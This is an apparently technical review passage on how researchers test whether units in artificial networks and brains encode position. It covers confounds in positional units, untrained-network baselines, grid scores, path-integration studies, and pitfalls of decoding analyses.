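Even without any effect of the first token, a unit can look positional because it responds to words that are more common at some positions than others. Encyclopaedia articles tend to open with a name and a definition, and programs with lines that load other code. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on the word "import" and 0 on everything else, and that in a collection of programs this word makes up 10% of the first 50 tokens and 0.1% of the next 950. Position then explains about 8% of the unit's variance. With a thousand programs, position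 would explain an average of only 0.1% of the variance of an untuned unit, so the 8% would pass a test against chance. Removing the first token would hardly change this figure.

The end of the curve can be misleading too. If the texts vary in length, only the long ones contribute to the later positions, and they may differ from shorter ones in subject and style. Voita and colleagues used only full-length texts, so the same texts contributed to every position.

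Averaging causes a less obvious problem. Many first-layer units in GPT-2 Small respond to the general character of the preceding text. Gibson describes one that is active in Commonwealth English. Words such as "colour" and "favour" raise its input, while "color" and "favor" lower it. Attention heads average these contributions, and an average over few tokens varies more than one over many. Suppose each token's contribution is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a unit is active if the average exceeds 0.5. The unit will be active in 31% of texts at token 1, 16% at token 4 and 0.6% at token 25. Its activity does depend on token index, but only because more text has accumulated. Some units that are active only at the first few positions might work this way.

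### Controls for content

Researchers remove the effect of document openings by recording on passages of equal length that begin at random points in long documents. "Import" is then about equally common at every index, so the apparent tuning of the "import" unit disappears. The passages often begin in the middle of a sentence, which may affect the first few positions.

Shuffling the tokens within each passage has the same effect on word frequencies, and also removes patterns such as the regular position of a verb in a sentence. But the shuffled text is nonsense, so a unit that responds to position only in grammatical text could lose its tuning. A tuning curve that persists after shuffling is therefore more informative than one that disappears. Neither method removes the averaging effect, because the amount of preceding text still grows with the index.

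Repeating one token throughout the text, similar to Gibson's kernels, removes the extra variation at the start, because an average of identical contributions doesn't vary more there. This input is even less natural than shuffled words. In another test, Gibson used real text and substituted the word "the" at each position in turn, which keeps the current word fixed and its context intact.

Researchers can also place the same paragraph at the start of a text, after 100 tokens of unrelated text and after 500, then compare the unit's activation on the same words. A change could come from the position number, the amount of earlier text or its content, so they should repeat the test with several different preceding texts. In a model with learned position vectors, they can also change only the position numbers, for example by giving a paragraph with nothing before it the vectors for positions 501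 to 600.

In the table, "stays" means that the curve over positions keeps its shape. The last two columns show whether the unit's activation changes on the same words. The third row describes the unit that compares 1/*n* with a threshold, for the case where the start token remains first.

| What drives the unit | Random windows | Shuffled tokens | One token repeated | Other text placed before the passage | Only position numbers changed |
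|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Words common in openings | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | No change | No change |
| Share of attention on the start token | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | No change |
| An average over earlier words | Stays | Stays | Disappears | Changes | No change |

Researchers can separate the effect of learned position vectors from all other causes by changing only the position numbers. This test doesn't work for a rotary model, because adding the same amount to every position number has no effect on any unit. In these models, researchers have to vary the text before the passage instead. If the activation changes by the same amount whether the added text is 500 tokens of news, code or fiction, the amount of text is a better explanation than its content.

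## Comparing with untrained networks and other training choices

A unit can be tuned to position itself, with every confound held fixed, even if training did not produce that tuning. The tuning may come directly from inputs that vary with position, or from how the architecture combines them. If training did produce the tuning, the task may still not have required it, because another network might learn the same task without such units.

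Researchers can't settle either point from one network's scores, so they need a second set of activations for comparison. They can score the network's inputs the same way as its hidden units, which shows how much spatial tuning is already present in the inputs. They can record activations from an untrained network with the same architecture on the same trajectories. Or they can record from a network trained on a different task, such as naming the objects in photographs, or on the same task with differently encoded outputs.

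### How random weights produce place fields

Place fields can appear in a network without any training. An untrained unit adds up its inputs with random weights. If each input changes gradually as the agent moves, the sum does too, so a map of the sum across the floor has smooth, randomly placed peaks and troughs. A unit that outputs zero whenever the sum is below some threshold is active only around the peaks that rise above it. If the sums follow a normal distribution and the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, these units are active on about 2% of the floor on average. In a small room with only a few peaks, many units would be silent everywhere, and most of the others would have a single compact field.

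*Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak, 2025) models real place cells in much the same way. These cells have a single bell-shaped field in a small environment, but several fields of varying shape and size in a large one. The model applies a threshold to a random landscape and reproduces the statistics of how the fields are arranged relative to each other. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* also tries to explain place-cell behaviour with untrained networks, arguing that learned input connections cannot easily account for many of the phenomena. Neither result shows that hippocampal connections are random, since learned weights could produce fields with the same statistics. Together, though, they mean that a compact field is only weak evidence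 of learning.

### Object-recognition networks in a virtual laboratory

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial units in networks that had never been trained on a spatial task. They built a virtual laboratory containing a square area, 2 units wide, where an agent could stand at any point of a 17-by-17 grid. At each of the 289 locations, the agent took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart. The networks processed each of the 6,936 pictures separately, with no memory and no signal about the agent's movements.

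Two of the three networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, scan an image with small filters. The third, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and processes them much like the tokens of a text. Luo and colleagues used two versions of each network, one trained to recognise objects in photographs and one with random weights. Neither version was trained on the virtual room.

They classified the units by criteria from earlier spatial research:

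- A place unit needed a field that covered at least 10 pixels of the activation map and at most half of the environment. If one pixel is one grid point, that is anything from 3.5% to 50% of the area.
- For directional tuning, they treated the unit's mean activation at each of the 24 headings as an arrow in that direction and averaged the arrows. The average has a length of zero if the unit is equally active at all headings, and it is long if one direction dominates.
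- For border units, let *b* be the mean activation within three grid points of one wall and *c* the mean activation in the centre. The score is (*b* − *c*) ÷ (*b* + *c*) for the wall where it is highest, and it had to exceed 0.5. Activity near that wall therefore had to be more than three times as strong as in the centre.

These rules are permissive. A place field that fills a 4-by-4 square in one corner has a *b* of 12/51 and a *c* of 1/121 of its peak, so it scores 0.93 and also counts as a border unit. Its border score based on wall coverage, described earlier, would be only 0.20. The rule for place units has no minimum for spatial information and no test against chance.

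Every location contributed the same 24 headings, so the fields can't come from an uneven mix of headings, though they could still come from differences in the view.

Many units in both early and late layers of the trained VGG-16 met the criteria. Most showed mixed selectivity, often for place and heading together. Luo and colleagues also found spatial units in the networks with random weights.

They then trained linear decoders to infer the agent's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall. They trained the decoders on pictures taken at 30% of the locations and tested them on the rest. For every network, trained or untrained, the decoders did clearly better than random guesses and better than a fixed guess, such as the centre of the area, which is off by about 40% of the area's width on average. Decoders for the trained VGG-16 were more accurate than those for its untrained copy.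 In the trained network, accuracy was higher for the middle and late layers than for the early ones, but it dropped for the last hidden layer.

Decoding unseen locations is easier than it may seem, because most of them are next to a training point. With 30% of the grid points in the training set, about 94% of the remaining points away from the walls have a training point among their eight neighbours. Neighbouring points offer similar views, so the decoder mostly has to interpolate, which is why Luo and colleagues expected decoding to work. Neither of their baselines uses the pictures. A decoder that works directly from the pixels would be a more demanding baseline, because it would show how much of the decoded information was already available in the pictures.

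### Removing the most spatial units

To test whether the decoders depended on the spatial units, Luo and colleagues ranked the units by the peak activity of their fields, the number of their fields, their directional tuning or their border score. They removed the highest-ranked units and trained new decoders on the rest. Decoding errors hardly grew even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number at random gave similar results.

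In a second analysis, they ranked the units by the size of their weights in the original decoders. Removing the top-ranked units impaired decoding more, and the impairment increased with the number of units removed. Decoding was still possible after they removed a large share of the units, which suggests that many units carry some information about position.

The first analysis shows that a linear decoder can do without the units with the highest spatial scores. It is weaker evidence that the decoder can do without place units in particular. A typical place cell in a small room has only one field, so removing the units with the most fields may have spared the most place-like ones. The new decoders could also compensate for lost units by relying on others with similar information. And since the networks never had to use the agent's location, the results concern only the decoders that the researchers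 added.

Ranking units by decoder weight can overstate the contribution of units with small activations, unless researchers first give all units the same variance. If one unit's activations are ten times smaller than another's, it needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect on the prediction.

### The reviewers' objections

eLife's editors called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. In the public reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, the third reviewer objected that the units had not met the standards that neuroscientists apply to real cells. The clearest evidence for the paper's argument would be units that respond to place whatever the heading. These were a small minority, and the examples in the paper were much more weakly tuned than cells in the brain.

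The same reviewer argued that the other unit types resembled their namesakes only superficially. Unlike real head-direction cells, the head-direction units also varied strongly with place, which suggests that they detected particular objects in the room. When a landmark moves, the preferred directions of head-direction cells in the brain all rotate together, including those that face away from it, which would not happen if each cell detected a different object. The border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a certain angle, whereas many border cells in the brain respond regardless of heading.

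The first reviewer was concerned that Luo and colleagues had used only one environment. Its walls had strong oriented patterns that differed from view to view, so simple edge detectors might have been enough to identify a location. The reviewer also pointed out that spatial cells in rodents persist in darkness, when a network that depends on pictures would have no input.

No network in the study had to navigate. The third reviewer considered linear decoding a weak test of spatial ability and suggested having a network navigate, then disabling its tuned units. The second reviewer asked why grid cells were missing and objected that learning from spatial errors had in effect made the networks spatial. That was a misunderstanding, since only the decoders learned from spatial errors and the networks' weights stayed fixed.

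Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null model, not an explanation of the brain. They argued that anyone who claims a special role for a newly discovered cell type should first check whether it also appears in a network without a spatial purpose. They planned to blur the pictures to match a rodent's eyesight, to vary the environment and to test how the units respond when it changes. The version that eLife published on 28 August 2024 is labelled "Not revised" and contains none of these experiments.

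The study is useful as a null model. If units in an untrained network meet a criterion, meeting it is not evidence of learning or of a spatial function. To conclude that place cells in the brain are mere by-products, researchers would also have to show that real cells are no more numerous, no sharper and no more reliable than the null model's units. The third reviewer made this point, and the study does not compare its units with neural data in this way.

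### Comparing hidden units with their inputs

In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024) scored a network's inputs as well as its hidden units. Their agent wandered around a 1 m square room. Each input was a map of smoothed random numbers, so it varied with location but had no compact field. A recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units received these inputs with noise and up to 20% of the values masked, and learned to restore the complete values. Training also penalised high average activity.

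After training, about 10% of the hidden units were active, defined as having a mean activation above 0.1 Hz (the model's activations represent firing rates). About 80% of these active units, or about 8% of the whole layer, had spatial information above 5, compared with an average of 0.29 for the inputs.

Leaving out nearly silent units is reasonable, but the cut-off affects the count. A unit that reaches 1 Hz in a field covering 3% of the floor averages only 0.03 Hz, which is below the 0.1 Hz limit, so it counts as inactive even though its field is sharp. When Wang and colleagues varied the settings of the *Time Makes Space* model, they applied that limit to each unit's peak rate instead of its mean, so the percentages from those runs aren't directly comparable with the 10%.

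The value of 5 is also hard to compare with other studies. By the usual formula, a unit that is evenly active in one field and silent elsewhere scores above 5 bits only if the field covers less than 1/32 of the floor, or about 3%. But the paper gives the bins as 30 cm squares, and only about 11 of these fit in the room, which would limit the score to roughly 3.5 bits. The paper also describes the weights in the sum as the probability of the cell firing, whereas the usual formula uses occupancy. Taken literally, this gives a score of (1/*f*) log₂(1/*f*) for a field that covers a share *f* of the floor, and any field smaller than about 32% would then exceed 5. The description may contain an error. The contrast between inputs and hidden units is still informative if the same formula was used for both numbers.

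Hidden units can score higher than their inputs without containing more information about position. Suppose an input equals 0.5 in one half of a room and 1.5 in the other. Its spatial information score is 0.19 bits. A hidden unit that subtracts 1 from this input and sets negative results to zero outputs 0 in one half and 0.5 in the other, and scores 1 bit. The hidden unit's score is about five times higher, but it only distinguishes the same two halves.

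The comparison shows that the network turned broad, weak variation into sharp fields. It can't show how much of this sharpening was due to learning, because an untrained network with a threshold can also sharpen smooth inputs. The penalty on activity probably contributed. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, all the active units became place units by their definition.

### Measuring a lattice with the grid score

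Much of the argument about training choices concerns grid-like units, whose fields form a triangular lattice. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) consider the grid cell the most surprising single-neuron response yet found. A lattice is a much more specific pattern than a single field, so finding one in a trained network seems to be strong evidence that the task produced it.

Researchers measure the pattern with a grid score. They shift a copy of the unit's activation map by every possible distance and direction and correlate it with the original each time. Plotting these correlations gives a new image, called an autocorrelogram, in which a triangular lattice produces six peaks around the centre. They then cut out a ring that contains the six peaks, rotate it, and correlate it with the unrotated ring. If ρ₆₀ is the correlation after a rotation of 60 degrees, and so on, then

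grid score = min(ρ₆₀, ρ₁₂₀) − max(ρ₃₀, ρ₉₀, ρ₁₅₀)

A triangular lattice matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but not by 30, 90 or 150. In an idealised ring whose values follow a cosine with six peaks, the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees are 1 and the other three are −1, which gives a score of 2. A square lattice, with four peaks, scores −1.5 because it matches itself when rotated by 90 degrees. Parallel stripes, with two peaks, score −1.

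Real maps are often mixtures, for example a lattice that is stronger in one direction. If a share *a* of the ring's variance comes from the six-peaked pattern and the rest from stripes, the score is 3*a* − 1. To pass a threshold of 0.3, *a* must be at least 43%, and to pass 0.1, at least 37%. Two maps that look almost the same can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and a map can pass either threshold even when stripes account for more of the variance than the lattice does.

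### Grid units and path integration

Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to output an agent's coordinates from its velocity, a task called path integration. Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, also trained a network on path integration, but its location targets were the activities of simulated place cells. Both groups found grid-like units, so it seemed natural to conclude that path integration leads to grid cells.

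Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained many networks on path integration with different settings and found that most learned the task without developing grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended on how they encoded the target location, and how many they counted depended on the threshold for the grid score.

The encoding of the training target matters because it can favour a pattern with a particular spacing. Sorscher and colleagues used a common target, simulated place cells whose activity has a peak in the middle and a dip around it. This profile, known as a difference of Gaussians, is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, and it can be broken down into waves of different lengths. If the two curves have equal volume and widths of σ and √2σ, the strongest wave has a length of about 5.3σ. Three waves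 of this length, at angles of 60 degrees to each other, add up to a triangular lattice with a spacing of about 6.2σ. With a σ of 12 cm, the spacing is 74 cm, and doubling σ doubles it. In a single bell curve, longer waves are always stronger, so it favours no particular spacing.

A network with limited resources performs best when it represents the strongest waves in its targets. The choice of targets can therefore favour a lattice and determine its spacing before training begins. This explanation doesn't apply to Cueva and Wei's network, because its targets were coordinates.

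Sorscher, Mel and colleagues responded in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that their theory had already specified the conditions under which grid units appear, including suitable targets and activations that cannot be negative. On this view, the theory predicts failures under other conditions, so those failures don't show that the result is fragile.

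The two groups agree that training on path integration doesn't lead to grid units in every network, but they disagree about how to interpret the extra conditions. The models help to explain why the brain has grid cells if the brain meets those conditions for independent reasons, but they explain much less if researchers choose the conditions because they produce lattices. "NeuroAI: If grid cells are the answer, is path integration the question?" (Frey, Mathis and Mathis, 2023) raises this issue.

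Another model supports part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case. Pettersen and colleagues trained a recurrent network to path-integrate so that its location could be decoded, and it developed place-like units. *Decoding the Cognitive map*, an earlier version of their study, reports that the network did not learn grid-like units, although the centres of its place fields clustered in a hexagonal pattern in open rooms. One network that path-integrates without grid units is enough to show that the task doesn't require them. They could still be useful in other conditions, such as when the network is noisier or has fewer units.

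### One network with both kinds of unit

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* describes a network that learns to predict an agent's next sensory signals. Its training targets contain neither place cells nor coordinates. The network has 2,048 units, and each unit's outgoing recurrent weights are either all positive or all negative, a biological constraint known as Dale's law. Half of the units receive noisy, partly masked sensory signals along with the agent's speed and change of heading. The other half receive input only from other units.

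A unit counted as place-like if it had spatial information above 0.2, fewer than three fields, and at least 35% of its activity in the largest field. It counted as grid-like if it had at least four fields and a grid score above 0.3. In the main network, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like. Lowering the grid-score threshold to 0.1 increased the number of grid-like units from 58 to 542, or from about 3% to 26% of the network. Many of the additional units had fields that formed a triangular pattern locally but were distorted near the walls.

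The researchers also trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random parts of training. These networks had an average of 299.4 place-like units, with a standard deviation of 4.9 (less than 2% of the mean), and 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2 (64% of the mean). The researchers suspect that part of the variation in grid-like units comes from the grid score, because all ten networks had periodic units that looked similar.

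This variation makes it harder to judge which parts of the model matter. When the researchers removed the Dale's law constraint, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When they made each unit's bias trainable, it fell to zero. But these counts are only 1.4 and 1.6 standard deviations below the average over seeds. If each count comes from a single network, as the description suggests, an unlucky seed could explain much of the drop. For Dale's law, the maps are better evidence than the counts, because the fields that remained without the constraint were stripes or irregular clusters.

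Ten seeds for each version would make the comparison more reliable. With a standard deviation of 19.2 in both groups, the difference in the average number of grid-like units would have to be about 18 to be significant at the 5% level. For place-like units, a difference of about five would be enough.

Both kinds of unit still appeared in the model when the researchers removed the movement signals, so grid-like units do not need explicit velocity input. The network could presumably infer movement from the changing sensory signals. An earlier attempt to connect a network for place-like units with a second, motion-driven network produced stripes and irregular fields but no triangular lattices.

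The researchers then varied the noise, the masking and how fast activity decays, and trained one network for each of 1,000 combinations. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like units, which they counted with the lower threshold of 0.1, were more common with more noise and did not appear when a large share of the input was masked. This kind of training thus seems to produce place-like units under fairly general conditions and grid-like units under more specific ones.

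### What each comparison can establish

The conclusion depends on which difference between the networks researchers examine. The table applies when they use the same trajectories, position bins and scores for every network.

| Comparison | If the scores differ | If they are similar |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units and inputs | The network changed how clearly single units reflect position, with or without learning | The input already had this degree of tuning |
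| Trained and untrained network | Training changed the tuning | The score is no evidence of learning |
| Network trained on the task and network trained on another | Something about the task or its training data affects the tuning | The tuning isn't specific to the task |
| Same task with other targets or constraints | The tuning depends on that choice | The tuning is robust to that choice |

Training can change which units have place fields even when the overall score stays similar. Suppose 35 of 100 units have place fields before training and 40 have them afterwards. Training might have kept the original 35 and added five more. But if only 14 units have fields both times, which is the overlap expected by chance, then 21 units lost their fields and 26 others gained them. Researchers usually have an artificial network's starting weights, so they can compare each unit's maps from before and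 after training.

A trained network can also differ from its untrained copy in ways that have little to do with what it learned. For example, training may make the weights larger or the biases more negative, and a more negative bias alone can produce smaller fields. Randomly reordering the trained weights within each layer keeps their sizes but destroys their learned arrangement. If the reordered network has the same fields, the sizes of the weights were enough to produce them. Researchers should repeat the reordering several times and use several untrained networks, because one random network may have unusually many or few spatial units.

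To test whether a task needs spatial units, researchers have to compare networks that perform it equally well. If a network without grid units makes twice as many errors as one with them, the comparison doesn't show that good performance is possible without the units. If the two are equally accurate, including in new rooms and on longer paths, the task can be solved at that level without grid units, though a network that developed them may still rely on them.

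## Position information spread across many units

A layer can encode position accurately even if every unit in it has a low variance ratio. The ratio measures each unit separately, but the next layer receives all the activations and can add or subtract them.

### A hundred weakly tuned units

Suppose 100 units share a tuning. In each unit, position contributes a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 19, so the variance ratio is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. Averaging the activations preserves the position signal and, if the noise is independent across units, divides the noise variance by 100, to 0.19. The average therefore has a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84, but a search for individual units with a ratio above 0.1 would reject all 100.

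Averaging doesn't remove noise that the units share. If the noise in any two units has a correlation of *c*, the noise variance of an average over *n* units is 19 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*). The table gives the ratio of the average.

| Noise correlation | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the ratio stays below 0.35 no matter how many units there are, because the shared noise has the same effect on the units as a change in position. Suppose instead that 50 units become more active along a corridor and the other 50 become less active. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the shared noise, and the ratio is 0.85 again.

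Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022), in *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, measured this limit by recording up to about 500 hippocampal cells at once in mice running along a 120 cm track. A typical cell's variance between positions was 0.41 times its variance within them, which corresponds to a variance ratio of about 0.29. A linear decoder that used all the cells had a median error of 9.38 cm. When the researchers independently shuffled each cell's activity between runs, which preserves the tuning but removes the noise correlations, the error fell to 5.15 cm. Accuracy levelled off at an estimated 346 to 1,402 cells with the real data, but with the shuffled data it kept improving over the whole range they tested.

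Researchers who combine cells from different recording sessions unintentionally remove these correlations. *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* combines cells this way to decode which of four maze regions a marmoset was in, although each cell was only weakly selective for place. Decoding might have been less accurate if the same cells had been recorded together. *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex* reports that position decoding improved with every neuron added, tuned or not, and showed no sign of levelling off, though it might with more neurons than the researchers had.

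Researchers can record all units in an artificial network at once, so the recordings preserve the correlations between units. These correlations are normally strong because variables such as heading or route affect many units together.

Units with different fields can also jointly encode position. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) trained a network to predict an agent's next camera image in a Minecraft world of 40 by 65 lattice units. They counted each of 128 units as "on" when its activation was in the top 10% of its values. One such on/off unit provides at most 0.47 bits about position, while identifying one of the world's 2,600 lattice squares takes 11.3 bits. From the units' on/off states at two places, a linear decoder estimated the distance between the places with a mean error of 7.89 lattice units and the direction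 with a mean error of 30.6 degrees. They also report that the average field covered 9.79% of the world, but a figure near 10% is likely for any compact field because the threshold turns every unit on for 10% of the samples.

### Rotating the axes

Single-unit scores also depend on the axes along which researchers measure a layer's activity. Suppose one unit outputs a position signal *p* and another outputs independent noise *n*, each with a variance of 1. The first unit's variance ratio is 1 and the second's is 0. Each pair of activations is a point in a plane, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new values, (*p* + *n*) ÷ √2 and (*p* − *n*) ÷ √2. Position and noise each contribute 0.5 to the variance of each new value, so both ratios are 0.5. The rotation loses no information, because adding the two new values and dividing by √2 gives *p* again.

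The between-position variances add up to 1 before and after the rotation, and a similar result holds for any layer. Let **a** be the list of all activations in one sample, **R**(*b*) the list of the units' means in bin *b*, and **m** the list of their overall means. The squared length |**v**|² of a list is the sum of its squared entries. Summed over all units, the between-position variance is then

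Σ *p*(*b*) |**R**(*b*) − **m**|²

where *p*(*b*) is the occupancy of bin *b*. A rotation *Q* turns every sample **a** into *Q***a**. Since *Q* is linear, it turns the means into *Q***R**(*b*) and *Q***m**, and the sum becomes

Σ *p*(*b*) |*Q*(**R**(*b*) − **m**)|²

Rotations don't change lengths, so each term stays the same, and so does the sum. The layer's total variance, the average of |**a** − **m**|², stays the same for the same reason. The between-position share of the total variance is therefore unchanged.

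Rotation can change the average of the units' separate ratios. If the noise in the two-unit example has a variance of 9, the ratios are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. After the rotation, each new value has a between-position variance of 0.5 and a total variance of 5, so both ratios are 0.1. The layer's share is 1 ÷ 10 before and after the rotation.

### When single units are the right axes

Whether the original axes have any special status depends on what the network does with the activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a language model's input. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix and the next weights by its inverse changes the meaning of each entry in the embedding but leaves the model's outputs the same. The paper calls such axes non-privileged.

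A function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom to rotate. For example, setting negative values to zero turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The rotated network therefore computes something different. This encourages features to line up with single units, although *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that they often don't.

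There is evidence that the unit axes matter in trained networks. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the alignment of activations with unit axes to functions applied to each unit separately. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), image classifiers trained from different random starting weights resembled each other more along their own unit axes than along arbitrary ones, and the resemblance decreased as the researchers gradually rotated the axes. Still, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that networks don't need a unique set of axes to reach a given accuracy.

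Single-unit scores are most meaningful right after an activation function, as in the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward layers. In the residual stream, a unit may show no position tuning because position is encoded along directions that don't line up with individual units.

### Training and testing a decoder

Decoders don't require researchers to choose the right axes in advance. Wang and colleagues used a simple decoder for their model of the hippocampus. The decoder compares the current activation pattern with the mean pattern in each position bin, taken from the activation maps, and picks the bin with the closest match.

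This method handles shared noise badly. In the earlier corridor example, where unit A outputs *p* + 3*h* and unit B outputs 3*h*, the mean patterns for the two halves are (0, 0) and (1, 0). In the first half, where *p* is 0, a heading of +1 gives (3, 3), which is closer to (1, 0), so the decoder picks the wrong half. It is right for two of the four combinations of position and heading, which is no better than guessing. A linear decoder avoids this because it can subtract B from A.

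Researchers often decode position with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The result depends on how they divide the data into training and test sets. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a decoder that uses the 512 hidden units of a recurrent network to estimate how far away the agent was, or will be, at other time steps. The researchers trained it on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest, which avoids most of the overlap between training and test data that a random split of time steps would create.

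Testing a decoder on new visits to familiar places also differs from testing it on new places. Suppose a layer has one unit for each of 100 squares, which outputs 1 on its own square and 0 elsewhere. A linear decoder trained on visits to all the squares locates every visit correctly. If 20 squares are missing from the training data, their units are always 0 during training, so the decoder learns nothing about them and gives the same answer for all 20. If the units' activations instead rose steadily with x and y, the decoder could locate squares missing from its training data. Failure on new places therefore doesn't mean the layer lacks position information, but success shows that the code has some spatial order. Leaving out a whole corner is a harder test than leaving out scattered squares, which a decoder can locate by interpolation, as with the image classifiers in the virtual laboratory.

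Errors are easier to interpret in units of distance than as an R². A decoder with a root mean square error of 10 cm has an R² of 0.88 in an evenly visited corridor 1 m long and 0.999 in one 10 m long. Gornet and Thomson report a mean error of 5.04 lattice units, nearly the same as they get by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 4 lattice units in each direction to the true position. Always guessing the centre of their world would be off by about 20 lattice units on average if the agent visited all places equally often.

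Single-unit scores can sometimes predict what a decoder will rely on. In *Multiple types of navigational information are independently encoded*, a study of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal region, removing the cells with the highest spatial information reduced decoding accuracy faster than removing random cells. In the image classifiers, however, removing the most spatial units made little difference.

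### Many units and few places

A linear decoder with more weights than training samples can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. *From Text to Space*, for example, describes a search of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, while the model guided an agent across a 5-by-5 grid. The grid appeared in one of six text formats, which included coordinates, rows of symbols and prose. Each layer had 4,096 recorded values, but each format had at most 500 samples (50 trials of three to ten moves). For every layer and format, the decoder's R² on its training data was exactly 1.0.

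On test data, the decoders did better than decoders trained on shuffled labels. This is a weak baseline, because those decoders had strongly negative R² values, and always predicting the average would have given about zero. Decoders trained on one format mostly failed on the others. The model may represent the grid differently in each format, but decoders fitted to so few samples would transfer poorly even if the formats partly shared a code.

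In each format, hundreds to thousands of individual units per layer were significantly correlated with the agent's presence on particular squares. No unit was correlated with the same square in all six formats, so many of these correlations probably reflect the wording. However, 448 units tracked the agent's x coordinate in every format, mostly in middle and deep layers, and 258 tracked its y coordinate, mostly in early layers.

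*From Text to Space* takes this as a sign that the model, unlike the brain, doesn't represent position by recognising specific places. The evidence for this is limited. The search for single-square units involved about 3.3 million tests per format, 25 times as many as the search for x units, so its significance threshold was 25 times stricter. If the agent visited all squares equally, each accounted for only about 4% of the samples. 4,096 is also the width of the model's residual stream, where single entries have no special status. A weighted sum of many entries could mark one square in every format even if no single entry does.

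When there are few places, accurate decoding doesn't show that a layer reflects their layout, even with unlimited data. If the layer's mean patterns for 25 squares are linearly independent, as is likely with thousands of units, a linear decoder can assign any coordinates to them. Researchers could randomly swap the squares' coordinates and still decode the false coordinates accurately on new visits to the same squares. To show that the layer reflects the grid's layout, they need to test on squares left out of training, or show that the true coordinates are easier to decode than swapped ones.

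*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* trained a small GPT-2 model on random walks through 4-by-4 grids. Linear decoders, tested with 500 examples per layer, recovered a square's coordinates with an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 and about 0.93 in layer 8, after which the score levelled off. The typical error per coordinate fell from about one square to about 0.3 squares. The squares had new random names in every walk, so the decoders can't have linked particular names to locations. The model must have combined the moves in the walk to infer where each square was.

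With only 16 squares, a high R² could also result from 16 distinct patterns in no spatial order. The directions along which the patterns varied most are better evidence for a coordinate system. By layer 7, the top two matched the grid's x and y axes, even though the researchers found them without using the coordinates.

The paper also reports that the decoder's weights for x and y were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, and concludes that the coordinate system is Cartesian. The small cosine is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in the model's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.04.

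### Decoders that do the work themselves

A decoder with several layers may compute position itself instead of reading out a position that the network has already computed. Given enough training data, it could even compute an agent's location from camera pixels. Its accuracy therefore shows that the network layer it was trained on contains enough information to determine position, but not that the network has computed it.

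Arghal and colleagues compared a linear decoder with one that had a hidden layer, using activations from GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds. Each decoder received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, the decoder with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly, and the linear decoder 39.1%. The researchers infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

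The linear decoder's design could also explain the gap. It adds a term for the activations to a term for the coordinates, so a change in the activations shifts the score for "wall" by the same amount at every square. Such a decoder can hardly produce a different map for each grid, even if the model encodes the grid linearly. A linear decoder with separate outputs for each square, like the one in *From Text to Space*, would be a fairer test.

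Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the decoder that predicts the agent's next ten moves. They argue that if the decoder were planning the route itself, larger versions should do better. Two-layer decoders did best overall, ahead of four-layer ones. This makes it less likely that the decoder plans the route but doesn't rule it out, because a larger decoder may also do worse by overfitting the 3,000 training trajectories.

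Another control is to train the same decoder on a different network's activations. Gornet and Thomson compared their predictive network with an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs single images. In a circular corridor with two identical red rooms, the mean decoding error was 0.071 lattice units for the predictive network and 5.004 for the autoencoder, which confused the two rooms. No decoder could tell which red room a single image came from, so the predictive network must have used earlier images.

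Even a simple and accurate decoder may read out information that the network ignores. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, a decoder can still use its activation, but the network can't. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes a network that encodes images of a two-room maze and learns to predict how the encoding changes when an agent moves. Position was almost perfectly decodable after a single pass through the training data, even in versions that never learned to predict well. In three training runs, plans based on the network's predictions did worse than random actions, while the decoder's R² remained at 0.99. The plans did poorly because the test images differed slightly from the training images.

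High decoding accuracy is unsurprising when the maze image never changes except for a dot marking the agent. The dot's x coordinate is then a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, so a linear decoder could recover it from the pixels without any network.

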